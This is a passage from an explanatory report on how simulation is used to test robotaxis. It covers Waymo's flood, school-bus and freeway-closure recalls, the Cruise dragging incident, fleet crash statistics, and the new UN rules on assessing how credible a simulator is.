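Recordings of real roads don't show what would have happened if the car had acted differently, so Zhang and colleagues used the CARLA simulator, where they could rerun the same scene with a different action. Two world models failed to match the second run. The match improved substantially when the researchers projected the recorded objects into the new camera view and let the model fill in only what the recording didn't show. The test covered very short periods in which other road users didn't react, so it left out the hardest part of the problem, which is predicting their reactions.

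A what-if result supports weaker conclusions when the simulated change would have altered more of the event. The Santa Monica estimate is good evidence that earlier braking made the impact much gentler, assuming the same approach speed and the same path for the girl. It is weaker evidence that a human would have hit her at 14 mph, because that figure depends on one modelled response time. It can't show that the car drove more safely than a careful human would have, because both drivers have the same approach speed in the comparison.

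Combined results from many replays can support comparisons, such as the claim that the software reacts better than NIEON in the conflicts tested. Estimating a crash rate also requires data on how often the software gets into such conflicts, including those it creates.

Engineers could test some of the assumptions directly. They could place an SUV and a child-sized dummy on a track, drive a real Waymo car past at 17 mph, and measure how soon it brakes. They could also have volunteers drive past a virtual school in a simulator, without warning them about the child, and record their approach speeds and reactions. Neither experiment could show whether the girl would still have run out if the car had been moving more slowly.

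## Failures of deployed robotaxis and what simulation had covered

Engineers can replay a robotaxi's failure in simulation, and they can also ask whether the tests before its release could have caught the fault. Answering that question mostly requires test records that robotaxi companies don't publish. But recall filings, investigations and news reports describe what the cars did, and this is often enough to work out which part of a test would have had to be accurate enough to reveal the fault.

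### Floodwater in San Antonio

In its February 2026 announcement of its world model, Waymo included a generated scene of a suburban cul-de-sac under stagnant floodwater and said its software masters complex scenarios in simulation long before encountering them on public roads. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, drove into a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Landymore reports in *Waymo Admits Its Robotaxis Have a Small Issue With Driving Into Floodwaters* that the water swept the car into a creek, where it stayed for four days. Waymo had opened its service in the city only in February, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026).

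Waymo then recalled all 3,791 of its driverless cars. According to the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The filing leaves the cause of the defect blank and doesn't mention simulation. Public records therefore don't show which simulations Waymo had run, or whether any included a flooded high-speed road. The filing does help to weigh four possible explanations.

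Waymo may never have tested its software on a flooded 40 mph road. The published scene doesn't establish whether it did, because the scene was a demonstration and shows a flooded cul-de-sac, where the water is still and a slow car can easily stop. On a 40 mph road the water may be flowing, and stopping risks a collision from behind. The filing limits the defect to "higher speed roadways", so the software may have handled floods on slow streets correctly, and Waymo may have tested it only there.

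The simulated water may have been unrealistic. A car floats once it displaces its own weight in water. A 2,200 kg car with an underside of 8 square metres floats when the water rises only about 28 centimetres above the underside, and a current can push it sideways before then. AlpaSim's physics module keeps the car on the ground, so in a similar simulator the same car could drive through the flood, even if the images were perfect. Waymo has not disclosed whether its simulator lets a car float.

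A test may also have had the wrong pass rule. This fits the filing well, because the car noticed the water and slowed down but then made the wrong decision. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* describes tests in which Waymo scores each simulated scenario for collisions and serious injuries, and an empty car that drives into a flood causes neither. Waymo has other kinds of test, and one may have had a stricter rule. But a rule that simply rewarded stopping for water would not work either, since Landymore also describes a Waymo that blocked a busy road in Austin because of a shallow puddle.

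Finally, Waymo may have known about the risk and accepted it. On the day of the accident, the company changed its operating limits to exclude "additional operating conditions" with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. The word "additional" suggests that some limits already existed, so Waymo had presumably decided how much bad weather the cars could drive in. A few weeks before the accident, another Waymo had needed a tow from a flooded crossing in San Antonio. Neither fact shows that anyone at Waymo had estimated the chance of a car being swept away and judged it acceptable.

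The most likely explanation is a bad decision rule that the tests either never exercised or exercised without counting the resulting behavior as a failure. To tell which, an investigator would need the list of scenarios, the results for that software version and the criteria for passing.

### Why the interim fix was not enough

The interim fix used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from roads that might flood. Cars in Atlanta still drove into floodwater in May. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the flooding had begun before any flash flood advisory (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). A passenger whose car got stuck three times said it entered one flooded road at normal speed. If so, the fault differed from the one in San Antonio, because the car apparently didn't recognise the water as a danger at all.

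If a fix depends on weather information, the whole procedure needs to be tested, including cases where warnings arrive late or not at all. Waymo didn't answer the paper's question about how a car would respond to a burst water main, which no weather service would predict.

By late May, Waymo had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). In November the opposite problem appeared in San Francisco, where cars stopped at flooded junctions and blocked other traffic. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes one standing in a crosswalk. Waymo paused the service, then paused it again the following week before the next storms arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Pausing service avoids the hazard, but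 the cars then collect little evidence about how they would handle it.

### Stopped school buses

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software could then classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could drive on while the arm was still out.

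The car would have passed a simulated test that ended once it had stopped. To catch the fault, Waymo had to run the test until the bus pulled in its arm, and repeat it with the new release. The feature had caused no such problem before the prediction software changed, so a pass from before the change was no longer good evidence.

Waymo first noticed the behaviour by monitoring its cars in service. It sent a correction to every affected car between 5 and 17 November, after "successful validation", according to the filing. The Austin school district still counted its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after the correction. The Straits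 Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

One incident shows how a correction could pass its tests without solving the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also records that five other vehicles passed the same bus. In a simulation where the remote assistant always gives the right answer, the Waymo would have waited. To catch this failure, the test had to include human mistakes, either by using real assistants or by giving simulated ones a realistic error rate.

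### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

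These faults call for different tests. A simulator has to produce realistic signs and cones and feed them through the perception software to reveal a recognition failure. A test that gives the planner the exact position of every cone would miss this failure. Revealing the wrong priority requires a scenario with a closed lane and another hazard at the same time. Software could pass one test with only cones and another with only a stopped truck, and still swerve through the cones when both are present.

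Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, none with a collision. California then banned the cars from its freeways. *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the state's motor vehicle department said the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after May. Waymo stopped freeway service nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles, this time before a remedy was ready.

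In one of the November incidents, a car tried to overtake police vehicles that were holding back traffic. A library of construction zones with cones would not contain this kind of closure, because only the behaviour of the police marks it. Waymo issued a separate recall after a car followed an officer's directions at a junction and then had a collision when something briefly hid the officer (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026)). To reproduce that, a tester would have to hide the simulated officer after the signal.

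### A power cut and a dragged pedestrian

In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic. A test with one car at one dark junction could easily miss this problem, because waiting cars can obstruct a city when there are a few hundred of them. To catch it, a test would have needed to include the whole fleet and the services its cars share.

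Remote assistance is an example of such a service. If 500 cars each request help once every ten minutes, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds to answer, the resulting 50 requests a minute would keep 25 assistants constantly busy. With only ten on duty, the queue would keep growing, even though every car and assistant would pass an individual test.

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, failed after a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

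A simulated run that ends at the first impact can't reveal this fault, however accurate it is up to that point. A tester might even have accepted the result, since the first impact was hard to avoid. To reveal the fault, the scenario had to continue after the collision, with a person under the car and a realistic simulation of what the sensors could still detect. The pass rule also had to treat pulling over, normally the safe response, as a serious failure when a person was under the car.

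### Crash rates across the fleet

Waymo's crash record is nevertheless very good. Its latest comparison, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over that distance, and 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo had about three of the serious crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. Three crashes are consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes over that distance, so the reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent if the human figure is right.

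Waymo's crash data come from the reports that all operators must file with NHTSA, and include crashes regardless of fault. The human figures come from police records for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers adjust them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, they also assume that 32 percent of human crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in these crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the human rate were more than five times too high.

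Waymo's own staff carried out this analysis, although earlier versions passed peer review and anyone can download the data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends the statistics but grants that outside evaluators should do more of this work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, has since published its own comparison in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026):

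| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer injury crashes | 35% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police |
| Austin | 84% fewer injury crashes | 4% more crashes of the kind people report to police |

The two agree closely on injuries. The city figures are hard to compare because they measure different outcomes, and the IIHS total is based on only 64 driverless Waymo crashes. The IIHS researchers also had to judge from each report whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

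They mainly criticize the reporting system, which requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily. The researchers found 50 comparable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox, but couldn't calculate a crash rate for either company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which covers every company but can't show how often any of them crashes. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out that the reporting gap leaves no common standard for judging the companies' safety claims.

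The comparison also has limits that better reporting would not remove. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating it is a lower standard than matching a careful driver. Waymo also combines results from all its software releases, which could hide a fault present in only one.

Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths separately. Even with no deaths, it would need to reach RAND's threshold of 275 million miles. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that this would take perhaps 20 years. Waymo now gives more than half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, so it can collect the miles much faster.

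### How a low average can coexist with repeated failures

Most of the failures described above hardly affect these crash statistics. The car in San Antonio was empty, Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed-lane incidents, and its comparison excludes freeways. The statistics measure harm that has occurred, and driving past a school bus is dangerous but usually causes none.

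The size of the fleet explains much of the rest. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's cars drove nearly 4 million miles a week. At that mileage, a fault that caused a dangerous incident once in 10 million miles would cause about 20 a year, enough for news reports, an investigation and a recall. If one in 50 of those incidents seriously injured somebody, the fault would add only 0.002 serious-injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Twenty such faults would cause more than one incident a day, but would add only 0.04 serious-injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of the human rate.

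NHTSA used similar reasoning when it opened its school-bus investigation after a single incident in Atlanta. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA (2025) concluded that similar incidents had probably already happened. A growing fleet can also have more crashes even as its crash rate falls. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet expanded, but the company's crash rate per million miles is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

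A low average injury rate is good evidence that Waymo's cars have prevented many injuries in ordinary city driving. It is weaker evidence about rare hazards, because identical cars can fail in the same way at the same time. Seven cars entered closed lanes on the same day in May. If a sudden flood caught dozens of occupied cars on low roads, more people could be seriously injured in one evening than in all the fleet's driving so far.

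### Forecasts and later outcomes

A fair test of simulation would compare a forecast published before a launch with what happened afterwards. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes "simulated deployments", in which Waymo estimates the collision rate its cars would have had and compares it with human benchmarks. Waymo acknowledges that these estimates depend on correctly predicting how people would have reacted to its cars. But neither Waymo nor any other robotaxi company appears to have published a forecast rate that outsiders could check against later crashes.

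The nearest substitute is Waymo's 2021 simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, which the company still cites as evidence of how many deaths its cars could prevent. In the three crashes that the software neither avoided nor made less severe, another vehicle had hit the car from behind. The pattern is similar on real roads, where Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

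This agreement is encouraging but modest evidence for the simulator, because an engineer could have predicted without one that a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. The Chandler study also gave no crash rate to compare with the later record.

Even a published forecast would take time to check. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had about seven injury crashes in 8.6 million miles. That count is compatible with any forecast between roughly 3 and 14, so only a very inaccurate simulator would have failed the test. Forecasts of more frequent events, such as requests for remote help or stops that block traffic, would be much quicker to check and would cover some of the failures that injury statistics leave out.

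## How regulators judge simulated evidence

In much of the world, manufacturers of driverless cars will soon have to convince a government authority that their simulators are accurate enough to support the conclusions they draw from them. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. It adopted them in two votes because the countries involved belong to two different treaties.

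### Two treaties and two dates

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, more than half of the parties took part in the unanimous vote. A manufacturer that gets approval in one of these countries can sell the car in the others without further checks.

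Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, Canada and China. The agreement does not provide for mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start bringing some or all of a GTR into its own law, or to explain in writing why it can't.

Regulation 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives them six months to do so. Individual countries can still opt out. The secretary of the UNECE working party behind the rules also told reporters to expect them to take effect in January 2027, but UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the date at roughly a month after the June vote. GTR 26 has existed since that vote,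 but it does not bind manufacturers until a country puts it into national law.

Neither instrument automatically permits driverless cars on public roads. electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as a common framework that countries can base their own approvals on.

### Why the rules rely on an argument

Most vehicle rules set a test and a limit, such as a maximum stopping distance. The new rules for automated driving rely less on fixed tests than on three requirements for manufacturers, as Japan's representative explained in a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer needs a *safety management system*, a set of audited procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. It also needs a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the car poses no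 unreasonable risk. After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor it and report dangerous events.

Regulators take this approach partly because nobody knows which numbers to put in a fixed test. The rules require a car to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver", but nobody has agreed on how to measure that. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, says NHTSA has acknowledged that the data, methods and metrics for such performance standards "do not yet exist". Developers could also tune their software to a fixed set of tests, as they could to a public digital twin.

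The safety case has to show that tests cover the conditions in which the car will drive. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the main passages of Regulation 185. Scenarios must include normal driving, emergencies and faults in the car. Assessors judge the combined coverage of simulated, track and road tests, so a manufacturer can fill a gap in one kind of testing with evidence from another. Because road driving is one of the three kinds of test in the quoted passages, Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, overstates them when it concludes that miles driven are not evidence.

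Coverage also depends on the list of conditions. A manufacturer might divide its operating conditions into five levels of rain, four of light and six types of road, and test all 120 combinations. The coverage would be complete, but if standing water isn't on the list, the tests might not include a flooded road.

### What a manufacturer has to show about its simulator

The requirements for simulators grew out of earlier UN guidelines. A 2024 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024), turned those guidelines into draft legal provisions. The EU had already included a version of them in its rules for approving fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). These requirements call for a documented check called a *credibility assessment*.

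Suppose a manufacturer wants to use simulation to show that its car stops for a pedestrian at night in rain. In the simulation, the car is driving at 50 km/h, detects the pedestrian 35 metres ahead and starts braking half a second later. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, it stops after 26.6 metres. Following the order of the EU version, the manufacturer would have to deal with six subjects:

1. *Management of the tools.* The manufacturer has to keep the versions of the simulator that produced its evidence, trace each result to a version, and show that its staff are competent. If engineers changed the rain model in May, a comparison with real rain from April doesn't support the runs they made in June.
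2. *Description and limits of use.* The manufacturer has to state what the simulator models, what it assumes and where it stops being reliable. For this claim, it would have to state whether the simulator includes drops on the camera lens, headlights reflected in wet asphalt and laser pulses scattered by rain. If the rain model is reliable only up to 10 millimetres an hour, the results can't support a claim about a cloudburst.
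3. *Verification of the code.* This step checks whether the program solves its own equations correctly. Under constant braking, the braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity. From 50 km/h with a coefficient of 0.5, this gives 19.7 metres. The simulator should give the same figure, and a smaller time step should hardly change it.
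4. *Validation against real data.* The manufacturer has to choose what to compare and how large an error is acceptable, and justify both. Here it would drive the real car towards a dummy in dark clothes on a wet track at night, and compare when the car detects the dummy, when it starts braking and where it stops. It would also need to check the sensor and tyre models separately. If the simulated car detected the dummy too late but had too much grip, it could stop in the right place for the wrong reasons.
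5. *Treatment of uncertainty.* The manufacturer has to estimate how far errors in the inputs, the settings and the model itself could change the result.
6. *Documentation.* An assessor has to be able to follow the claim in the safety case back to the simulated runs, the version of the simulator and the real tests that support it.

The fifth step can change the conclusion even when the simulator looks accurate. Suppose the track tests show that the real car sometimes detects the dummy at only 30 metres, and that the friction coefficient of wet roads in the area can be as low as 0.4:

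| Detection distance | Friction coefficient 0.5 | Friction coefficient 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 35 metres | Stops with 8.4 metres to spare | Stops with 3.5 metres to spare |
| 30 metres | Stops with 3.4 metres to spare | Hits the pedestrian at 12 km/h |

The car can cope with either problem alone but not with both. The manufacturer could limit the car to 40 km/h on rainy nights. At that speed, it would stop in about 21 metres even in the worst of the four cases. Credibility assessment is most useful when it leads to changes like this in how the car drives.

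The assessment is weaker as a guarantee. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the rules set no clear benchmark for sufficient validation. If the manufacturer ran 20 matched tests and the simulator never passed a case that the real car failed, the false-confidence rate in such conditions could still be about 15 percent. An assessor would have to decide whether that evidence is good enough to support a claim about pedestrians.

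A new standard may make these judgements more consistent. ISO (2026) published a qualification scheme for virtual test environments in October, with criteria for open-loop and closed-loop tests. It doesn't cover validating individual simulation models, so a manufacturer would have to show separately that its simulated camera responds to rain as the real one does.

### Tests by the authority

An authority can also run its own *confirmatory tests*. Under the GTR, each country decides whether to use them. According to a European Commission explanation listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the assessor chooses scenarios that fit the car's features, its operating conditions and the claims in the safety case. The tests can be virtual, as long as they stay within what the simulator can represent.

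A virtual confirmatory test can show whether the manufacturer picked only easy scenarios. But if the authority runs the test on the manufacturer's own simulator, it will repeat the simulator's errors. For example, if the simulated pedestrian is too easy to see in the rain, the authority will get the same false pass as the manufacturer. Only a physical test would reveal the error, so the authority would do best to use simulation to find the most doubtful cases and then test those on a track.

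UNECE's working party is preparing a guidance document to help authorities apply the rules consistently. It gives explanations and examples, including some on simulator credibility, but adds no obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). At a meeting in July 2026, experts dealt with nearly 60 requests for changes. The World Forum could adopt the document in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulation 185 should take effect before that, in January, so the first assessors may have to work from a draft.

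The regulation itself also has gaps. In a paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the United Kingdom points out that some requirements have no matching instructions for assessors, and vice versa. Testing and credibility are on the agenda for a second phase of work, which starts in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and is due to produce draft changes by January 2029.

### The earlier European rules

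EU authorities have more practice because they have been able to approve fully automated vehicles under Regulation 2022/1426 since 2022. The scheme was limited to 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. In March 2026 the Commission began lifting the limit, starting with cars that park themselves in a car park without a driver.

For these cars, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets out a procedure much closer to a traditional driving test. The car may not exceed 30 km/h. It must stop for the smallest road user it is designed to detect in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and at the top and bottom of a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass criteria. Fixed tests are practical here because a car park contains a limited range of situations, while no list of positions could cover a whole city.

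Guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) on applying the EU rules includes a technical appendix on simulator credibility. The JRC later added advice on the tests that approval authorities carry out (JRC, 2025).

### The United States, China and the United Kingdom

The United States voted for GTR 26, but American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts after a vehicle is on the road. No federal official has to accept a company's simulator before its cars go on sale, though states can set their own conditions for testing. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the technical staff to approve safety cases in advance. In July 2026 NHTSA began to update its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods. It will accept comments until July 2027.

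China also voted for the GTR. Its representative told the UNECE working party that China's national regulation is based on the draft GTR but has additional and more detailed provisions. China's requirements for simulated evidence could therefore be stricter than the UN's, depending on which provisions it has expanded.

The United Kingdom belongs to the 1958 agreement, so Regulation 185 will apply there unless the government opts out. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the rules to help bring automated vehicles to British roads. A vehicle with UN approval will still need the government to authorise it as self-driving under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act's standard, a careful and competent human driver, is almost the same as the UN's, so British officials will have the same difficulty measuring it.

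### Can a world model pass?

The UN rules are meant to be technology-neutral, and that principle does not exclude generative world models. But credibility assessment developed around simulators whose equations engineers can write down, and some of its steps work poorly for neural networks.

Managing the tool is no harder than usual. A developer can store the network's weights and the random numbers behind each run, so that an assessor can repeat it exactly. Verifying the code is possible but reveals much less than it would for a braking calculation, which has a correct answer to compare with. Engineers can confirm that the program carries out the network's arithmetic correctly, but the rain it generates may still look wrong because the network has no stated equation for rain.

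The limits of use are also harder to state for a world model. If validation shows that a physics-based rain model is accurate at 5 and 15 millimetres an hour, an assessor has some reason to trust it at 10, because the same equations apply. In a world model, the appearance of rain depends on the training recordings, which may include very few examples of 10 millimetres an hour at night on a road with trams. The developer needs validation data for many more combinations of conditions, because accuracy in one is weaker evidence of accuracy in another.

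A developer can validate a world model without equations by comparing a real car's behaviour with its behaviour in generated video. An error in stopping distance means the same thing whatever produced the images. The comparison needs independent data, because a company might train both its driving software and its world model on recordings from the same fleet. If people in dark raincoats are rare in those recordings, the software may be bad at detecting them and the world model bad at drawing them. Validating on more recordings from that fleet could miss both faults.

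A world model could therefore plausibly meet the requirements for a narrow purpose, such as producing camera images close to recorded drives while a conventional simulator tracks positions. It is very unlikely to meet them for events that have no real data for comparison, such as Waymo's generated tornado.

The second phase of UN work includes end-to-end driving software. Japan has raised concerns that such software is hard to inspect, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. The same concerns apply equally to an AI that generates the test.

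### Critics and defenders

Critics disagree mainly about who should check the evidence. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, supports safety cases but warns that without independent assessment they could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It wants NHTSA to arrange outside verification if the agency adopts safety cases, and to require companies to report miles driven as well as crashes. The objection is strong in the American system because the company that built the simulator would otherwise be the only one to judge it.

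The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports the GTR but thinks its requirements for simulators are too detailed, particularly those on staff qualifications. It argues that assessors should look at whether the simulator's output is reliable, not at who works on it. That is reasonable when the output can be compared with real tests. When there are few real tests, as with rare events, assessors have to rely mostly on how carefully the company built and checked the simulator, though staff qualifications are weak evidence of that care.

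The Alliance also doubts that any country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the GTR envisages. If so, independent review could become a formality even where the law requires it. Another objection is that people injured in a crash in the United States could obtain a company's safety documents and use them in court. A frank list of a simulator's known weaknesses would be very useful to them, so companies may have a reason to be less frank. The Alliance wants legal protection for internal safety analyses, but this could hide evidence from people with a legitimate claim.

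Both organisations agree that the comparison with a competent and careful driver needs objective criteria. Under the draft guidance, manufacturers explain how they interpret the standard, so the company being assessed is the first to define it.

Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, welcomed the UN's uniform requirements in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), because they help prevent the fragmented national approaches that had caused confusion and extra work for developers. Richard Damm, who chairs the UNECE working party, denied that getting all the large markets to agree had weakened the safety requirements. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, is more cautious. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, it supports the rules as the beginning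 of an evolving framework, not as definitive validation of the technology.

The best argument for the rules is that they require manufacturers to produce evidence that robotaxi companies have mostly kept private. After the San Antonio flood, for example, outsiders couldn't tell what Waymo had simulated. Under Regulation 185, an authority could look for this in the safety case, though the public might still not see it because a safety case contains trade secrets.

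### Robots

The UN rules cover cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. They don't apply to a robot arm in a factory or a humanoid robot in a kitchen.

In the EU, such robots fall under the Machinery Regulation of 2023, which requires an outside body to assess certain safety components that rely on machine learning. The regulation has no equivalent of the step-by-step credibility assessment for driving simulators. International standards for robots that work next to people limit how hard a robot may press or strike different parts of the body, and testers normally check this with a force sensor on the real machine.

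Physical measurement suits a robot that repeats a known movement. Nobody can measure in advance every movement of a general-purpose robot that plans its own movements to clear a table, so developers will want to rely on simulation. A measured limit on force also doesn't cover every danger, because a robot that moves slowly and gently can still hand a child a knife.
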